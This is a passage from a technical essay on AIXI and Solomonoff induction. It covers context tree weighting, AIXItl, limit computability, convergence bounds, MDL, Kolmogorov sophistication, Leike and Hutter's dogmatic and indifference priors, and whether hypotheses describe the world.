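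The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth D. A tree is either a single leaf or a branching with any tree of depth at most D − 1 on each side, so each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one. There are 5 trees for a maximum depth of 2, 26 for 3, 677 for 4 and 458,330 for 5.

After *a* zeros and *b* ones at a leaf, the probability that the next bit there is 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, which differs from Laplace's rule only in giving more prior weight to biases near 0 and 1.

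Instead of working with the trees separately, the algorithm keeps one full tree of depth D, the context tree. Each node n stands for an ending, and stores how many zeros and ones have followed that ending. Let $K_n$ be the probability that the KT rule gives to those bits, and let n0 and n1 be the two nodes below n. The algorithm then computes a value $P_n$ for every node, starting from the bottom:

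$$P_n=\begin{cases}K_n & \text{if } n \text{ is at the maximum depth}\\[2pt] \tfrac12 K_n+\tfrac12 P_{n0}P_{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first half of the second line covers the trees that stop at n, and the other half covers those that branch there. When a tree branches, any subtree on one side can go with any subtree on the other, so the sum over these pairs equals the product of two sums, just as ac + ad + bc + bd equals (a + b)(c + d). Veness and colleagues prove that the value at the root is exactly the weighted sum over all the trees.

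With a maximum depth of 1, we can check this by hand. There are only two trees, a single leaf and a branching on the last bit, and each has weight 1/2. Suppose the sequence starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The single leaf has then received two ones and two zeros, and the KT rule gives them a probability of 3/128. In the branching tree, one leaf has received the two ones and the other the two zeros. Each pair has a probability of 3/8, and their product is 9/64. The value at the root is half of 3/128 plus half of 9/64, or 21/256. With a 1 added to the sequence, the same steps give 33/512. Dividing 33/512 by 21/256 gives 11/14, the probability that the next bit is a 1.

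The recursion saves no work with two trees, but its advantage grows quickly with depth. With a maximum depth of 5, the context tree has 63 nodes and covers 458,330 trees, and each new bit affects only six nodes. At maximum depth D, going through the trees one by one takes time of order $2^{2^D}$ per bit, while the recursion takes time of order D. Veness and colleagues used a depth of 96 in five of their nine test games. At that depth, the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits, but each new bit updates only 97 nodes.

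This procedure never considers or eliminates an individual tree, although AIXI is usually described as doing both with its hypotheses. We can still recover any single tree by cutting the context tree back to the right shape, and work out its posterior weight from the stored numbers. In the example, the branching tree has a weight of 6/7. The trees are therefore closer to being present than the biases are in an urn, but as overlapping parts of one structure rather than as items on a list.

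The number of hypotheses depends on how we describe the algorithm. Veness and colleagues treat a tree together with its counting rule as one hypothesis, and point out that no environment with fixed probabilities is then among the hypotheses. If we instead count every tree with every possible setting of its leaf probabilities as a separate hypothesis, there are infinitely many. The algorithm stores the same counts and makes the same predictions either way.

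### An agent that plans with a mixture

MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that Veness and colleagues built, uses one context tree for each bit of its input. The trees use the agent's actions to predict its input, but they don't predict the actions themselves. To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture and keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It takes more samples of the actions that have done well so far. This sampling replaces AIXI's alternating sums and maximisations, which would take too long for all but the shortest horizons.

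The agent learned a series of small games without knowing the rules. It did at least as well as two earlier learning programs in every game that all three played. It needed between 2,500 moves of experience, in a simple maze, and five million, in a three-card version of poker, to get close to the best possible play. It took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds to choose a move.

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could perceive only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and a faint smell of food. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

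These results are from 2010. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to make it take random actions while it learned, because calculating the value of exploration in the Bayesian way required too much computation.

MC-AIXI-CTW has a world model in the full sense, since its context trees give the probability of any input after any action. It also depends on this model to act. In one game, the agent must listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up before opening a door. It averaged a reward of 3.97 per move when it planned with a search tree, and −0.97 when the designers replaced the search with random continuations after each possible first action. So an agent can contain and rely on a world model without containing each of its hypotheses separately.

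The shortcut works because one can choose the subtrees on the two sides of a branching independently in these trees. Veness and colleagues mention three larger classes of models for which the computation needed for prediction grows exponentially with the depth. Arbitrary programs don't divide into independent halves, and no shortcut can compute the full universal mixture exactly, because it is uncomputable.

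### Networks trained to imitate the mixture

A neural network can learn to predict like a mixture without anyone writing down a recursion. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences from random suffix trees, and others on the output of random programs for a small universal machine. On tree sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer's predictions matched those of context tree weighting, which are the best possible for such data. Grau-Moya and colleagues took this as a sign that the Transformer implements a mixture over trees, but any other way of computing the same function would produce the same predictions. The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, so they had not learned context tree weighting in general. Grau-Moya and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal.

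A recent result suggests that such a network could do well in training and still lose many of the hypotheses. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. Its additional squared error, averaged over environments according to their prior weights, is at most 0.7η, but in a single environment of weight w it can be of order η/w. For example, suppose a deterministic environment has a weight of about one in a million, and its opening symbols are about as improbable under the mixture. Replacing the predictor's next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin-flip guesses adds at most a hundredth of a bit to the expected loss, because the opening almost never occurs. In that environment, however, the guesses add 5,000 to the total squared error, while the exact mixture's total stays below about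 14. The paper is a preprint, and Li and Teng developed its proofs with AI tools and checked them themselves, but this construction is simple enough to verify directly.

### AIXItl runs policies, not environments

In 2003, Hutter took a different approach to making a computable agent, limiting programs to l bits in length and t steps of running time per cycle. He first considered applying these limits to the environments in AIXI's mixture. That agent would go through its hypotheses one by one, evaluating up to $2^l$ of them on every possible future. Hutter rejected it as useless in practice. In chess, for example, it would be guaranteed to beat only players that search all continuations in a reasonable time, and those play very badly.

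The agent he proposed instead, AIXItl, applies the limits to policies. Each candidate is a program that receives the history and prints an action together with a number, which is its claim about how much reward it will collect. AIXItl then performs the action that comes with the highest claim. Without some check, a program that always printed an enormous number would win every time. Hutter therefore admits a program p only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself:

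$$w_k^p \le V_k^{p\xi}\quad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

Here $w_k^p$ is the claim, and $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the reward that p can expect under the universal mixture from cycle k on.

Before its first cycle, AIXItl checks every string of a fixed length $l_P$ to find the valid proofs of this kind in a chosen system of logic. It keeps the programs that the proofs are about, except those longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs each program on the history for up to t steps. If a program has not finished by then, its claim for that cycle counts as zero.

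Checking the proofs takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$, but only once. After that, each cycle takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. Even with l = 40, this allows for about a trillion programs per cycle.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. This guarantee does not cover the reward that AIXItl goes on to collect. He acknowledges that a policy might act well but take unreasonably long to justify a high claim, in which case AIXItl would pass it over.

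The programs that AIXItl runs are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are environments. The universal mixture enters only through the inequality, as something the proofs are about. A proof about an infinite sum doesn't have to go through its terms. Hutter remarks that proofs can establish a high value without executing the short, slow programs that contribute most to it. An environment could therefore have most of the weight in the mixture and never run in AIXItl.

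Some candidate policies may contain hypotheses of their own. To show that good candidates exist, Hutter describes programs that approximate the best value under the mixture for a certain number of steps and then act on the result. Other candidates might resemble the device with two counters. AIXItl's selection rule does not depend on this difference, and the winning program can change from one cycle to the next. Even if each winner had a model of the world, the agent might not be using the same model over time.

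### What an approximation contains at a finite stage

Unlike AIXItl, AIXI is not computable, but some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if some program prints a series of answers that converges to the right one. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer, although we don't know how good that answer is. To compute anything beyond the limit computable functions, we would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

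The predictions M(xa)/M(x) are limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's choice of actions is not, at least on the usual definition for an agent with no last cycle. There are two obstacles:

- Two actions may have exactly the same value. The approximations to their values can then keep overtaking each other, so that the preferred action never settles down.
- The usual definition of value for an infinite future counts only those futures in which the inputs never stop. No finite amount of computing can confirm that a program will go on printing for ever.

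We can remove one obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. We then keep the current choice until another action is clearly better, and the choice eventually stops changing. We can remove the other by defining value cycle by cycle, so that a reward counts even if the inputs stop later. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI.

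The negative result holds for a particular choice of universal machine, so it is narrower than the claim that "AIXI can't be approximated." If the agent has a last cycle, as in Hutter's one-line formula, or if we define value cycle by cycle, Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable but leave open whether it is limit computable. Even this uncomputability result concerns a general method that works for every lifetime m. For any one lifetime, only finitely many histories matter, so a finite table of the right actions exists, although we may have no way of finding it.

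We can also ask how much of AIXI's definition is present while an approximation is running. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version of the Solomonoff prior by cutting off the running total for M(x), so that it covers only programs of up to L bits, run for s steps each, with an additional limit on the length of the output. At such a stage, a program can be in one of four situations:

| State of the program at this stage | Contribution to the total for x |
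|---|---|
| It has printed x | Its full weight, permanently |
| It has printed something that conflicts with x | None, permanently |
| It has printed only part of x, or nothing | None so far, possibly its full weight later |
| It is longer than L bits and hasn't started | None so far, possibly its full weight later |

In general, no one can tell whether a program in the third row is slow or will never print x. As s and L grow, every program is eventually run, but at any stage some have not been run yet. So the approximation always contains a finite collection of runs, many of them unfinished, rather than AIXI's complete list of hypotheses.

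An approximation doesn't have to run each program separately either. In the earlier example, the codeword 0110 meant "copy the rest of the input", and the program that prints a particular series of 100 coin flips was 104 bits long. A procedure that tries programs in order of length would reach this one only after about $10^{31}$ others, but a procedure that uses the codeword's meaning can add the program's weight, $2^{-104}$, immediately. To converge to M, a procedure must still eventually count the weight of every program that prints x.

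### Does an uncomputable function have parts?

Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI stores the knowledge it accumulates "in some form not specified further on the work tape". A work tape is a Turing machine's memory. But no Turing machine computes AIXI, so AIXI has no work tape that could hold the knowledge.

One can still argue that AIXI has internal parts, because the structure of its definition matters. The convergence theorem depends on the mixture's dominance over every computable environment, which also distinguishes a universal predictor from an arbitrary one. This dominance is a property of the function itself, however we write it down. On this view, every environment leaves a trace in the function, and it is natural to call these traces its parts.

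The case against this is that a function consists only of its inputs and outputs, and many definitions can pick out the same one. For example, 12 is both 3 × 4 and 7 + 5. It is divisible by 3 however we write it, but it doesn't contain a 7 just because 7 + 5 equals 12. The mixture's relation to each environment is like divisibility, because it holds under every definition of the mixture. A list of components with particular weights is more like 7 + 5, because we can shift weight between components, or replace distributions with programs, and get the same function.

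There is a stronger case for saying that Laplace's rule has parts than that AIXI does, because by de Finetti's theorem only the uniform weighting of coin biases produces the rule. Yet an urn can follow the rule without containing any biases. So even if a function divides into components in only one way, a system that implements it need not contain those components.

A machine with a halting oracle wouldn't need to go through the hypotheses to compute the mixture, though a defender of parts might point out that it would have parts like any other machine. It could query the oracle about whether the running total for M(x) ever exceeds 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries would determine M(x) to within 1/1024. Each query concerns the total, and the oracle answers it without running any programs.

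The argument against parts seems stronger to the extent that "part" means something we can inspect or change. It applies equally to the more dramatic claims about AIXI. If only procedures have parts, exact AIXI doesn't simulate any people, no matter how many programs in its definition describe them, and the question of simulated people arises only for devices that run such programs.

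## Does learning leave AIXI with one model?

AIXI begins with every program and discards those that conflict with its history, but this need not leave it with a single dominant program that would be its model of the world. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the shortest program for the data dominates the sum in the Solomonoff prior. This is a reasonable rule of thumb because each longer program has much less weight, but longer programs are also more numerous. As Poland and Hutter note in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Péter Gács proved in 1983 that for any fraction, however small, there are strings for which the shortest program supplies less than that fraction of the sum, M(x).

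The convergence theorem shows that the predictions approach the true probabilities. This doesn't imply that only one model survives, and the theorem's proof shows why.

### How the convergence bound works

Suppose the inputs are bits drawn from a distribution μ that has prior weight w in the mixture ξ. The mixture's other terms can't be negative, so ξ(x) is at least wμ(x). The natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the string x is.

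The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per bit. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that μ and ξ give to a 1 at step t, given the bits so far. Averaged over the two bits that μ might produce, step t adds at least

$$p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}\;\ge\;2(p_t-q_t)^2$$

to this sum. The inequality is a standard one. Since the whole sum can't exceed ln(1/w), we get

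$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(p_t-q_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac1w$$

where **E** is the average over the sequences that μ generates.

For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the right-hand side is 50 × ln 2, or about 35. If μ is deterministic, a prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, so the mixture can make at most 138 such predictions over an infinite sequence. For any μ, the expected number of steps on which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is below 3,500, but the bound doesn't determine when those steps occur.

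The only fact the proof uses about the other components is that their terms aren't negative. It doesn't use the posterior weight of μ, which can be tiny even when the predictions are excellent. An example adapted from Poland and Hutter starts with 1,000 theories of equal weight. Theory 1 predicts only 0s, Theory 2 predicts a single 1 followed by 0s, and so on up to Theory 999, which predicts 998 ones followed by 0s. Theory 1,000, the true one, predicts 1s forever. After five hundred 1s, 500 theories remain, and only one of them predicts that the next bit is a 0. The mixture therefore gives another 1 a probability of 499/500, although the true theory has a weight of only 1/500.

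The mixture in this example predicts the next bit much better than the distant future, since it gives "1s for ever" a probability of only 1/500. This difference matters for an agent that plans ahead. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, explains that the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps predicted ahead. Predictions about the whole infinite future have no such bound, although they still converge with probability 1.

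### Ties that no data can break

AIXI eliminates a hypothesis when one of its predictions fails, but many hypotheses make the same predictions as each other, so no observation can separate them. Suppose that one program of 100 bits and another of 103 bits print the same output whatever the agent does. Their prior weights are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-103}$, a ratio of 8 to 1. Any observation that eliminates one also eliminates the other, so the odds between them stay at 8 to 1 as long as both remain.

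Every program has rivals of this kind. We can put the reference machine's codeword for itself before any program without changing the output. If this codeword has three bits, a 100-bit program has equivalents of 103, 106, 109 bits and so on. Even if only these programs fit the evidence, the shortest would have 7/8 of the posterior weight and the next 7/64, and no further evidence would change these shares. On the program reading, therefore, AIXI never puts all its belief in one program.

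Ties can remain even if we treat these programs as different wordings of one hypothesis and count them together, as the distribution reading does. Two distributions can also tie while disagreeing about something. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the first component is a fair coin with weight 2/3. The second, with weight 1/3, is certain to give a 1 on the first flip and behaves like a fair coin afterwards. If the first bit is a 1, Bayes' rule halves the first component's weight and leaves the second's unchanged, so each now has half of the total. They make identical predictions from then on, so later bits can't settle their disagreement about how likely the first bit was.

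The universal mixture is one of its own components, and its posterior weight always equals its prior weight, so no other component's posterior weight can reach 1.

Data do single out one component in some smaller classes. If every component is a coin with a fixed bias and the true bias is 0.9, each flip adds about 0.53 bits of evidence against the fair coin on average, and the evidence grows without limit. Hutter explains that this reasoning extends to stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any sufficiently long run, but essentially no further. He thinks much of life lies outside this class, because one careless second in a car can have consequences that no later experience averages out.

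### Selecting one hypothesis

We can also force the issue by designing a predictor that always uses a single hypothesis. The minimum description length principle (MDL) selects the component ν that minimises

$$K(\nu)+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}$$

Here K(ν) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis ν, and the other term is the number of bits needed to encode the data x using ν. With the usual weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, MDL selects the component with the highest posterior weight. The common picture of AIXI, in which it settles on the simplest explanation of its experience and acts on that, fits an agent that uses MDL.

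The advantage of minimum description length (MDL) is practical. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* describes MDL as a common approximation for mixtures that would take too much computation. Poland and Hutter also regard ordinary machine learning as approximate MDL, since training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that network alone approximates a search for the MDL hypothesis.

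Hutter proved that if a countable class of probability distributions contains the true one, MDL's predictions about the whole infinite future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as the mixture's do.

MDL can make many more mistakes than a weighted vote before it settles on the true theory. Suppose it works through the thousand theories in order, always predicting with the first that fits the data. It selects Theory 1, predicts a 0 and is wrong, then selects Theory 2 and is wrong again, and so on for 999 mistakes. A vote among the surviving theories is wrong at most once, when only two are left. Whenever a weighted majority of deterministic hypotheses is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. The true hypothesis always survives, so if its prior weight is $w$, the vote makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, this is 100 mistakes,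 whereas MDL can make as many as there are hypotheses ahead of the true one, which could be about $10^{30}$.

The gap between MDL and the mixture persists when the hypotheses are probabilistic. For one form of MDL, Poland and Hutter give a bound with 1/w + ln(1/w) where the mixture's bound has ln(1/w), and they show that some classes come within a constant factor of this worst case. They also note that the gap can close under more favourable conditions, such as independent observations and a sensible prior. Neither method is guaranteed to predict well if no hypothesis in the class is true.

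Even MDL needn't settle on one model. Two distributions over bits show why. The first gives successive 1s probabilities of 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16 and so on, and the second gives them 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32, 31/32 and so on. As long as only 1s appear, the second's probability for the data, divided by the first's, is 0.667, 0.778, 0.726, 0.750, 0.738, 0.744 and so on, alternating below and above its limit of about 0.742. If the ratio of the prior weights exactly offsets this limit, the selected hypothesis changes with every bit, forever. The changes don't harm the predictions, because the two distributions become increasingly alike. Hutter accepts such oscillations and gives up on identifying a distribution.

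In the universal class, the selected hypothesis might be the mixture itself. If the mixture has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, MDL selects it whenever no other component has more than a thousandth of the total weight. An agent limited to a single hypothesis could therefore be as undecided as AIXI.

### When does a program deserve the name "model"?

A model should account for data with something simpler than the data, so a program that survives isn't necessarily a model of anything. The one that printed a hundred fair coin flips was almost entirely a record of the results.

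A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9 might produce 900 ones in 1,000 flips. A code based on these probabilities uses about 0.15 bits for each 1 and 3.3 bits for each 0, or about 469 bits for the whole string. Adding the short rule "independent flips with bias 0.9" gives a complete two-part description, in which the rule captures the regularity and the 469 bits specify what the rule leaves to chance.

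In the early 1970s, Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory of complexity, generalized this idea (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*). In his version, the first part describes a finite set of strings, and the second gives the data's position in a list of that set's members. For the biased coin, the main candidates compare as follows, leaving out a small overhead they all share.

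| Set that serves as the model | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All such strings with exactly 900 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| This string alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The first set doesn't capture the regularity. The other two give equally short descriptions in total, but the last includes every accident of the flips in the model. Semenov and colleagues call this last set "too specific", and among descriptions of nearly minimal length they prefer the one with the smallest first part.

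Kolmogorov's structure function describes this trade-off. For each number k, it gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains the string and can be described in at most k bits. For a typical string of this kind, the function falls from 1,000 to 464 once the description has about ten bits to specify the number of 1s. After that, each extra bit in the description saves only one bit in locating the string within the set, as happens when a model starts to memorise noise.

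The sophistication of a string is roughly the value of k at which this second stage begins. Moshe Koppel introduced the term in 1988 and defined it as the length of the shortest first part in any two-part description whose total length is within a few bits of the shortest possible. The biased flips have a sophistication of about ten bits. A thousand 0s and a thousand fair flips both have almost none, since the zeros contain no noise to separate from the rule and the fair flips contain no rule.

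Sophistication ignores running time. A table of perfect moves for every chess position would be enormous, but its sophistication is small because a short program could generate it from the rules of chess by searching all continuations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) observes that many complex objects lose their complexity in this way when computation is unlimited. Strings of high sophistication exist, but nobody can identify a specific one. AIXI's programs also have unlimited time, so a very short rule, such as some laws of physics with a specification of the observer's location, could generate a very rich history.

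A serious objection is that nothing inside a program marks where the rule ends and the data begin. If we call a program's first codeword the model and the rest the data, we can move any model into the data by putting the reference machine's own codeword in front of the program. In our coin-flip program, the first codeword would then mean only "behave like the reference machine", and the description of the coin would be part of the data. Accordingly, *Algorithmic Statistics* reports that if the model may be any computable function, including functions that give no answer for some inputs, the smallest adequate model has a length of about zero for all data.

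Koppel avoided this result by admitting only total programs, which finish on every input. The reference machine isn't total, so it can't serve as a trivial model for all data. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) adds that finite sets, computable distributions and total functions lead to essentially the same measure, which is good evidence that the measure doesn't depend on one definition. But all three classes exclude the reference machine by stipulation, and according to *Meaningful Information* they agree only up to a logarithmic term. For 1,000 flips this term is on the order of ten bits, as large as the rule we were trying to isolate. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that many of the existing definitions are unsound and that there may be no objective way to measure sophistication.

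Despite these problems, the distinction between rule and noise seems clear enough to be useful in a case like the biased coin. But we apply that distinction to AIXI's hypotheses from outside. AIXI's definition doesn't restrict the programs to total ones, and its choices depend only on the combined weight of the programs that fit, whether they contain a compact rule or a list of past results.

### What the agent never tries

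Permanent ties don't harm a pure predictor, because the tied hypotheses agree about everything still to come. But an agent's hypotheses also cover the results of actions it doesn't take. If two environments agree about Left but not about Right, an agent that always presses Left will never change the odds between them. The convergence theorem applies to the inputs the agent receives. Leike and Hutter therefore write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI learns the value of its own actions but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

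Their dogmatic prior shows how bad this can get. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a policy be its expected discounted average reward, which then also lies between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent's actions follow π. From the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now choose a small positive number ε and form a new mixture:

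$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because ξ is in it and gives every environment some weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every input the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their posterior weights at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. If the agent departs from π, its reward is 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. If it continues with π, its expected reward is the one ξ predicts for that policy. As long as this is more than ε, continuing is the only optimal action.

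Suppose ε = 0.01, so that ν has about 99 per cent of the posterior weight. Let π be "always press Right", where Right gives a reward of 0.02 every time and Left would give 1. The agent presses Right for as long as the policy's value under ξ is above 0.01. Its predictions of its own rewards become as accurate as the convergence theorem guarantees. But it remains 99 per cent certain that pressing Left would ruin it, though a single press would show that this is false.

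We saw earlier that any behaviour is optimal under some Bayesian mixture. Leike and Hutter show that this also holds for universal mixtures when only finitely many cycles count. Including every computable environment in the mixture therefore doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible expected reward, measured under another universal mixture.

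It is fair to object that nobody would choose so extreme a prior, since its reference machine must have a very short codeword for a world that punishes disobedience. The theorem also doesn't show how common milder versions are. But nobody has a principled criterion that excludes bad machines, and Leike and Hutter argue that the difficulty is more general. An agent that acts optimally for its prior doesn't explore enough to correct it, so the prior's bias can persist indefinitely. The remedies they mention are adding a separate drive to explore or making the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Either one changes the agent's decision rule, so the result is no longer AIXI.

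### Is the whole posterior a representation?

If learning doesn't leave AIXI with one component, perhaps its model is the whole weighted mixture. There is a good case for this, because the mixture, given the history, predicts the effects of any action, whether or not the agent takes it. The dogmatic agent has such expectations about Left, even though they are wrong. The mixture can also give probabilities that none of its components gives. After five hundred 1s, the mixture of the thousand theories gave the next 1 a probability of 499/500, while each surviving theory gave it either 0 or 1.

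However, the posterior is a poor model by the standard of two-part codes. To specify it, we need the prior and the entire history, including every irrelevant coin flip. Like the set that contained only the observed string, this specification does not separate a rule from the accidents. The posterior weights also have no fixed meaning, since we can redistribute weight among the components without changing any prediction.

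A second construction by Leike and Hutter, the indifference prior, shows that the mixture can lack a property its programs have. Suppose the agent will live for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that first reads m random bits, one for each cycle. Whenever the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to an ordinary environment program. Each program on this machine still describes a world in which actions can have effects. But whatever the agent does, every series of actions is equally likely to reach the environment. Adding up the programs therefore cancels these effects, and the mixture gives the agent's inputs the same probabilities for all possible actions.

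Experience doesn't change this, because the cancellation holds for complete histories of m cycles, so it also holds for the rest of a history after any beginning. At every point in its life, the agent expects its actions to make no difference, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Leike and Hutter concede that the machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime. But it is a permitted reference machine, and its mixture includes every computable environment.

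## Are the hypotheses about the world or only about the agent's inputs?

AIXI updates an environment's weight by Bayes' rule, using only the probability that the environment assigned to the latest input. The program that computes this probability may also compute the positions of a trillion stars, but this affects its weight only if it changes the predictions or makes the program longer. AIXI can therefore test a program's inner workings only through its predictions.

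### A universe and a pointer

Suppose the agent is a robot whose inputs are bits from a camera. One kind of program predicts them by simulating a whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, finding the camera in the simulation, and printing the camera's bits. The program has two parts, a description of the universe and a pointer. The pointer consists of instructions for locating the camera and translating its state into bits.

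In an example with invented lengths, one program uses 1,000 bits for the laws and starting conditions and 500 bits for the pointer. The competing program prints the inputs from a stored list compressed to half its length.

| Inputs so far | Length of the compressed list | Length of universe plus pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,500 |

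After a thousand inputs, the list has $2^{1000}$ times the weight of the universe. After a million, the universe has $2^{498{,}500}$ times the weight of the list. These figures ignore chance. If the laws leave a tenth of a bit undetermined per input, the weight of the universe hypothesis falls by a further factor of $2^{100{,}000}$ over a million inputs, but it is still $2^{398{,}500}$ times the weight of the list. Chance events that never affect the camera don't reduce the weight, because the probability of the inputs is a sum over all the ways those events could turn out.

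The pointer can be a large part of the total. Specifying one of $10^{80}$ places takes about 266 bits, unless the place has a short description. A universe with slightly shorter laws but vastly more places may therefore be a worse hypothesis. The physicist Markus Müller notes in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) that both the world and "your place in it" have to be simple.

The pointer also depends on what counts as the inputs, which the theory leaves to its user to decide. A camera's pixels are easy to write as bits, but a person's inputs might be the light on the retina, the impulses in the optic nerve or the experience of seeing. Each choice requires a different pointer.

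### Does the best program describe the world?

A realist about hypotheses holds that the best program of this kind describes the world that produces the agent's inputs. An instrumentalist holds that the program is a tool for predicting those inputs, and that any stars in it are intermediate steps in the calculation.

The best argument for realism is that the program's success would otherwise be a huge coincidence. There are fewer than $2^{1501}$ programs of up to 1,500 bits, so they can reproduce at most one in $2^{998{,}499}$ of the possible million-bit strings. If one of them reproduces the robot's inputs, luck is not a serious explanation, and it is natural to conclude that the world has laws like the program's. Müller, who later sets realism aside, counts this among the good reasons for it. A realist can add that observations can test the program's inner workings indirectly. The program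 computes parts of the universe that the camera hasn't seen yet, so an error in the simulated Jupiter can lead to a wrong prediction once the robot builds a telescope.

The best argument for instrumentalism is that some errors can never lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the agent's only input is whether a lamp is on, and the lamp alternates because a hidden counter switches it on at odd numbers and off at even ones. A 20-bit program simply alternates between "on" and "off". A 26-bit program adds one to a number at each step and reports whether the result is odd. The longer program describes the mechanism correctly, but the two programs always make the same predictions, so the shorter one always has 64 times the weight of the longer one.

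The realist can reply that the agent should open the box. If it can read the counter, a good program has to predict the digits too, and something like the counting program becomes the shortest. This is a fair reply for lamps, but it doesn't work for differences that no action would reveal. For example, one program could simulate our physics directly, while another could run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, until a computer made of those cells simulates the same physics. The second program could then read its output from the same simulated camera. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it penalizes the second program only for its extra length.

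If the detour adds ten bits, the direct program has 1,024 times the weight. On a reference machine with the Game of Life built in, the direct program might be the longer one by ten bits, and the odds would be reversed. One agent would be nearly certain that physics is fundamental and the other that a grid of cells is, and they would expect exactly the same inputs. Müller accepts this consequence. In his view, induction identifies a world only up to predictive equivalence, since its goal is to predict the future and not to explain it. (If the grid had inhabitants of its own, they might even try to influence the predictions, a possibility that belongs with the question of minds inside hypotheses.)

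The most general reason for favouring short programs does not support a reply that a realist might give, that simplicity is objective and that only one of the two machines measures it correctly. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so at most a hundred programs can have a weight of 1/100 or more, and at most a million can have a millionth or more. Sufficiently long programs must therefore have small weights. This would still be true if we shuffled the weights at random among the programs, so it is no reason to think that a program of 1,500 bits is more likely to be true than one of 1,510.

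The realist is safer claiming only what the equivalent programs have in common. The direct program and the detour both contain our physics, whatever runs it. The argument from success supports belief in that physics but not in any account of what runs it, because the relative weights of the equivalent programs depend on the choice of machine and no input can correct them.

### A prior for worlds that contain the agent

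Each of AIXI's environments is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns its inputs, so the agent is outside the world that the program describes. Rob Bensinger's criticism of AIXI starts from this separation. One could instead define a prior over programs that describe the entire world, including the agent. This prior has to be conditioned on the world being complicated enough to contain an observer.

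The two priors lead to different expectations. Suppose an empty world has a 10-bit program and the simplest world with observers has a 200-bit program. AIXI's prior gives the empty world $2^{190}$ times as much weight, so the agent should expect very dull inputs. The embedded prior excludes the empty world because nobody is there to receive inputs. The laws of physics seem to need at least tens or hundreds of bits, but perhaps not many more than the simplest world with observers. Some people take this as evidence that the embedded prior is better. They also point out that the laws of physics don't favour anyone's point of view, and that each of us can find a brain in the external world that seems to contain a copy of our own mind. Both facts look like coincidences if the world is just a machine for producing one agent's inputs.

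The argument from complexity is weaker than it appears, because the embedded prior excludes empty worlds without counting the complexity this adds. AIXI also discards empty worlds once it receives rich inputs. Its most probable hypothesis may then well be a simulated universe plus a pointer to the inputs within it, which is the kind of world the embedded prior favours. A brain in that universe would also be less of a coincidence, because a pointer to a stream of rich inputs is likely to lead to something with senses, and the simulation includes whatever is attached to those senses.

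However, if the program simulates the robot's computer along with its camera, the simulated computer produces outputs of its own. The program also receives the agent's actions from outside, so it needs a rule for what to do with them.

### Two models of the output wire

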